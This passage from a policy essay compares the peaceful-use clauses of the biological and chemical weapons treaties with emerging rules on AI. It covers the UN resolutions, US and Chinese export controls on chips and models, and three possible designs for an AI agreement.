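These programmes probably help an individual chemist more than any argument about the meaning of "hamper". They also partly answer the original complaint, though only partly because the OPCW can train someone to run a reactor through a fellowship but cannot order a government to license the sale of one. The programmes have grown alongside the Australia Group's controls without replacing them.

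The BWC's nearest equivalent is an online database, set up after a 2011 decision, where members can post requests for help and offers of it. By 2024 it held 76 requests and 30 offers. Many requests were for equipment or broader public-health capacity, while the offers tended to be for help with security and with putting the treaty into national law. Several delegations have called the database underused.

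### A cooperation mechanism for the BWC, 2022–2026

In 2022 the BWC's members decided to develop a mechanism, open to all of them, to support cooperation under Article X. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), this decision was key to reaching consensus at the 2022 review conference. The conference also created a working group to make recommendations on the mechanism and on several other subjects, including compliance and verification. A second mechanism would review scientific developments.

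Canada and the Philippines led the work on the cooperation mechanism. Their model had a steering group of 20 countries, a voluntary fund, extra staff, and a wider body where all members could raise concerns. Most of the agreement was on a mechanism to arrange practical help rather than judge compliance or rule on refused exports. The old demand for a tribunal remained but was no longer central to the negotiation.

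Funding remained a problem. Donors wanted their money spent on effective projects, and recipients wanted funding to be easier to get. Some donors elsewhere ask recipients to share the cost so that a project survives after the outside money stops, but poorer countries might not be able to pay their share.

In December 2024 the working group came close to agreeing that a special conference in 2025 should adopt both mechanisms. Because the group decides by consensus, Russia was able to block the proposal alone on the second-to-last evening. CBW Events describes the objection as an interpretation of the group's mandate that supporters of the conference did not share. Thirty-nine states then recorded their own interpretation of the mandate. They included the United States, Japan, Australia and most of the European Union, so many of the exporting states accused of neglecting Article X were now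 defending a plan to implement it.

The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, continued to work on the mechanisms separately from the main draft, which proposed measures including a laboratory network and fellowships. The 2022 conference had encouraged the working group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group's December 2025 session evidently did not settle the matter, because the Australia Group's members were still encouraging progress on both mechanisms at their June 2026 meeting, where the head of the BWC's support unit briefed them on the work. The cooperation mechanism was still unfinished four years after the decision to develop it. The next review conference is due in 2027.

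### Did the clauses bring developing states into the treaties?

Diplomats and scholars often describe peaceful-use clauses as the reward that persuaded developing states to join. This is plausible, because a country that has no chemical weapons and fears none gains little security from the CWC but still has to pay for inspections and paperwork, so it needs some other benefit. Zanders and French reasoned from this that Article XI "may be the sole reason" for many developing countries to join. They inferred this from a theory about states' interests, and confirming it for any particular country would require cabinet papers or parliamentary debates.

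Their own data suggest limits to the argument. In May 1998, leaving aside small island states, 17 countries had not signed the CWC, about two thirds of them in the Middle East or southern Africa. Egypt and several other Arab states refused to sign because Israel had nuclear weapons, and better access to chemicals would not have addressed that. Nor do trade benefits explain why Libya joined in 2004, as it abandoned its weapons programmes, or why Syria joined under threat of American air strikes.

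Even where trade did influence a government's decision to join the CWC, Article XI may not have been the reason. The CWC also restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries outside it, so a government worried about its supplies could have joined to avoid those restrictions, without expecting much from Article XI's promise of cooperation.

The BWC provides even weaker evidence. It had 189 members by May 2025, but near-universal membership does not show which article attracted them. Most talk of a bargain also came after the treaty was drafted. The peaceful-use clause may well have made it easier for some governments to defend joining, but there is little evidence that many would have stayed out without it.

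### Did they become a way to hold up verification?

Some governments are suspected of demanding trade concessions because they knew exporters would refuse, so that they could avoid inspections without openly opposing them. There is some support for this in the Ad Hoc Group's negotiations, where the dispute over export controls took up time and several of the states that pressed hardest on the issue also resisted the chairman's compromise in 2001. But their resistance doesn't reveal their motive, because a government that sincerely thought the text offered too little on trade would have done the same.

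The United States, not that resistance, brought down the protocol, and its main objections were to the inspections. Western governments may have had sound reasons for refusing any outside review of their licensing decisions, but their refusal had also contributed to the deadlock.

Linking cooperation to verification has both helped and hindered recent negotiations. The promise of a cooperation mechanism helped to secure the 2022 agreement that put verification back on the agenda. In 2024, Russia's objection blocked both the cooperation mechanism and the scientific review. If members insist on settling everything together, a government that dislikes any one part can delay all the others.

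The CWC is the clearest evidence that states can agree on verification while still disagreeing about trade. In June 1992, its negotiators had not yet agreed on export controls, parts of the inspection system or some of the chemicals to be listed. They finished the treaty that year, with both routine inspections of industry and short-notice inspections, and left much of the trade dispute for later.

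## What the record implies for rules on AI

The trade dispute that the CWC's negotiators left for later has spread to computer chips and AI. China has taken the dispute to the UN General Assembly, sponsoring four resolutions on peaceful uses of technology since 2021. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes on them show roughly how many governments share China's complaint.

### The resolutions on peaceful uses

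The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), reuses much of the treaties' language. It recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Under the resolution, measures against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons should not hamper that exchange, and states should not abuse the right in order to obtain such weapons. It also criticises "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries.

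Its main request is that states promote cooperation and keep no restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". That phrase comes almost word for word from Article XI of the CWC and is just as circular.

Unlike Articles X and XI, the resolution applies the right of exchange to technology in general and gives it to every state, including those that did not join the treaties. The 2024 text does not mention AI, but it is easily broad enough to cover it.

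The UN General Assembly's record of the 2021 resolution (2021) lists 78 votes in favour, 53 against and 32 abstentions. SIPRI (2024), a Stockholm arms research institute, counted 94 votes in favour in 2022 and 105 in 2024. Brazil moved from abstaining to voting in favour, although it belonged to two of the criticised export-control groups and had just chaired both. By 2024 the text had become milder in one respect. The 2022 version said that such groups should be open to all states, while the 2024 version asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates".

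The General Assembly adopted the fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said it had again passed by a large margin, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026). He explicitly linked the resolution to AI, which he said was developing quickly while the technological gap between North and South widened. He also condemned the abuse of export controls.

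Western governments have objected that China's real grievance is with American restrictions on China. According to SIPRI, they also argued that export-control groups help every state by publishing lists and guidelines, and that there was no evidence of a measurable effect on development. They cited studies that found that adopting export controls correlated with more trade in high technology.

The correlation is weak evidence, because countries with advanced industries have more reason to adopt controls. It also concerns the states that apply the controls, not the buyers they turn down. The point about China's motives is probably right, but it doesn't explain the other 104 votes in 2024. SIPRI thinks many of those governments were at least as concerned about Western sanctions, which often obstruct more trade than export controls do. If so, a peaceful-use clause in a weapons treaty would not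 help them much, since governments usually impose sanctions for other reasons.

States have agreed more easily on assistance than on restrictions. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a separate Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. It encouraged support for developing countries in civilian AI and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase vague enough for exporting governments to accept.

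That consensus may not last. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was not about access to technology, but it suggests that giving a UN body any authority over access would be hard.

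### Controls on chips and models

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The United States argues that China's policy of joining civilian and military industry means any high-technology export could reach the Chinese armed forces. But SIPRI notes that American officials have also spoken of using export controls to stay ahead of other countries in key technologies.

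The restrictions have been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Such a fee is hard to justify on security grounds, because it does not make the chip less useful to an army. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls were still in force in October 2026 and had helped to keep American companies in the lead, although Chinese companies were finding ways around them.

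On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a list of 40 that also covers biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban some exports, including AI that generates and alters malicious code, and require licences for others. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It would also exempt access to a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, where the model stays on the company's servers. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to begin registering transfers of the listed technologies at once.

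According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

The commerce ministry's spokesman gave China's reasons for revising its list of banned and restricted technology exports in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). He said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use the most dangerous tools against critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. He also said that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, and that all major economies already had such controls. Days later the same ministry objected to American measures, according to Beijing Review's *China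 firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

China's two positions are compatible on paper, because its resolutions oppose only "undue" restrictions, but it is hard to decide which restrictions are undue. A ban on exporting malicious-code generators is easy to defend. But a place in the global top ten measures a model's lead over its rivals, and a model could drop out of the top ten without becoming any safer. The ministry also said it would remove technologies from the export-control list once they were no longer advanced. The draft also covers large-scale polysilicon production for solar panels, which the ministry justifies by citing the use of solar power in space and defence. China, like the United States, appears to be protecting both its security and its commercial advantage.

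Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, which is that China used to rely on importing technology and now exports it too. A government's view of export controls depends a good deal on what its country buys and sells. China buys advanced chips and sells models, so it has reason to want open trade in chips and some control over models.

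### Can an AI export be put on a list?

The chemical and biological controls work largely because officials can list the items they cover. A laboratory can determine whether a drum contains thiodiglycol, for example. Advanced chips are reasonably well suited to this kind of control because they are physical objects that customs officers can count, and only a few companies can make the best ones. However, regulators have to keep revising the limits as chips improve.

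Models are much harder to list. 荣 applied the Chinese draft to several of them and found that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to ability, and neither size nor ranking shows whether a model is dangerous.

The draft's exemption for public technology covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which anyone can already download, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The draft therefore restricts a model that its maker can monitor and switch off, but not the models that nobody can recall. This is backwards as a safety measure but realistic, because a government can't retrieve files that people all over the world have copied. Chemistry has no close equivalent, because someone with a published recipe for mustard gas still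 has to make the gas, while anyone with enough computing power can run a model once its weights (the file of its parameters) are published.

General-purpose models also make it harder to separate peaceful from hostile exports. A supplier can sell a hospital diagnostic reagents without selling it a pathogen, but a model that can find and repair flaws in the hospital's software can probably also help someone attack another hospital. China's draft would restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

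Remote access partly resolves the conflict between sharing AI and preventing its misuse. A clinic in Ghana can use a model on a company's servers while the company watches for misuse and keeps the weights. Exporters of biological equipment have had no comparable way to supply a fermenter. But the company, or its government, can end the clinic's service at any time. A clause promising "access" to AI would therefore have to specify, as principle (j) does not, whether a subscription is enough or whether countries are entitled to models and chips that they control themselves.

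### Who has the technology

Governments negotiating over AI mostly do not own it. BWC members had the same problem with vaccines, but the problem is worse for AI because a few companies develop the most capable models.

Governments can still stop a transfer of technology. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least two billion dollars. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and the deal was off by August. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that in October DeepSeek and MiniMax completed China's new registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. In these cases the state decided whether companies could transfer technology, but it did not order them to share it.

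A no-hampering rule therefore suits AI better than one might expect, because governments would only have to refrain from actions they control. They would find it much harder to carry out a duty to supply models. They could more easily promise to pay for access or provide time on computers they own.

Many AI users outside China already depend on the Chinese government's choice not to restrict open models. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), wrote that an end to China's open models could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions that had adopted them as an alternative to American ones. She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi Jinping had called in July for both openness and "security and controllability",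 and argued that China had not yet decided how to balance them. The exemption for published models protects those already public, but does not guarantee that the next versions will be published.

### What a buyer would give up

A country that joins the BWC or the CWC gives up a class of weapons and can ask for civilian technology in return, though SIPRI points out that importers have to meet conditions. Under the NPT, for instance, states should supply sensitive nuclear technology only to recipients with effective safeguards. Principle (j) does not accompany a similar commitment to give up weapons, because the CCW's members have not banned autonomous weapons.

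An AI agreement could offer countries chips or access to models in return for commitments. A country might accept inspections of its large data centres, protect imported models against theft, or promise not to train very capable models without outside checks. Most developing countries would give up little, since they have no plans to train such models, but they also gave up little by renouncing chemical weapons.

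The more serious problem is that the most important renunciations would have to come from the United States and China. Both already have the technology, so each would be accepting limits in exchange for limits on the other, not in exchange for access. Other countries would have little part in that bargain. They would have some leverage if the agreement needed their help, for example to stop companies from moving to places with no rules or to prevent chip smuggling. Otherwise it is not obvious why the two leading powers would give them anything in return for signing.

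### Where a buyer could complain

Suppose a university in Kenya orders a thousand advanced chips for research on crop diseases and the exporting government refuses the licence. Kenya could raise the matter in the General Assembly, which could pass a resolution but could not order the sale. If both countries belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO), Kenya could also complain there, as China did when it requested consultations with the United States over US export controls. But WTO rules contain exceptions for national security, and the organisation has had no working appeals body since 2019, so a government that loses can stall the case by appealing.

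The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne. These may help in a crisis between the two countries, but they do not help a Kenyan university. In this respect, AI is in a worse position than chemistry, where a CWC member can at least take its case to the OPCW's Executive Council. It is in about the same position as biology has been since the BWC protocol failed in 2001.

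### Three ways to write an agreement

Writers on AI governance have drawn on the nuclear precedent in particular. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that a group of states regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together prevent outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, giving access to AI systems, and passing on part of the money that AI earns. Sharing money carries the least risk of spreading a dangerous capability, but it leaves recipients dependent on others for the technology. The comparison of designs below is an inference from the biological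 and chemical record, since no AI agreement has yet tested any of them.

Negotiators could rely on a no-hampering sentence alone by copying principle (j) into a new agreement, perhaps with "shall" in place of "should". At best, this would reassure governments that a rule on weapons would not extend to delivery drones or medical software, and it would not require a budget or a long negotiation. This option fits a narrow agreement on autonomous weapons reasonably well.

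The main drawback is that importing states would receive a promise they could not use. The Kenyan university would be no closer to getting its chips, and its government might feel tricked, as many developing states came to feel about Article X. The sentence would also fit badly into an agreement that limited the training of very capable models. The BWC bans biological weapons and leaves vaccine plants alone, but a limit on training would directly restrict civilian products, because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. A state could then argue that the central rule violated the agreement's own peaceful-use clause. Drafters would have to specify which kinds of hampering the agreement intended.

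**A treaty could back a duty to cooperate with funding and an organisation.** Members would fund the organisation to provide computing time, technical training and supervised access to models. It could also receive complaints about refused exports and require exporters to explain their refusals, but it could not overrule them. At best, this would give developing countries practical help, as the OPCW's fellowships do, and a reason to accept inspections. The arrangement would suit AI better than chemistry in one respect, because the organisation could let a researcher use a powerful system without shipping it anywhere.

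Funding would be a constant difficulty, but the larger problem is that civilian help can advance a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI body would therefore need to monitor how people used its computers, and some governments would resent that. Negotiators would also be wise to adopt the cooperation programme separately from the restrictions, to avoid a deadlock like the BWC's in 2024.

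States could agree only on restrictions, with no peaceful-use clause, and arrange access to AI through development banks, trade deals and separate AI programmes. The CCW's main negotiating draft of 2025 did roughly this by omitting the peaceful-use sentence. At best, the agreement would be short, no state could hold it up by demanding trade concessions, and development experts would handle the assistance. There is little evidence that peaceful-use clauses brought many states into the older treaties, so leaving one out might not deter many states from signing.

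However, it would leave importing countries dependent on whichever supplier would accept them as partners. China's commerce ministry has already promised easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The United States could offer similar terms to its own partners. Countries that joined neither group, or that wanted to buy from both, would have no common rule to appeal to.
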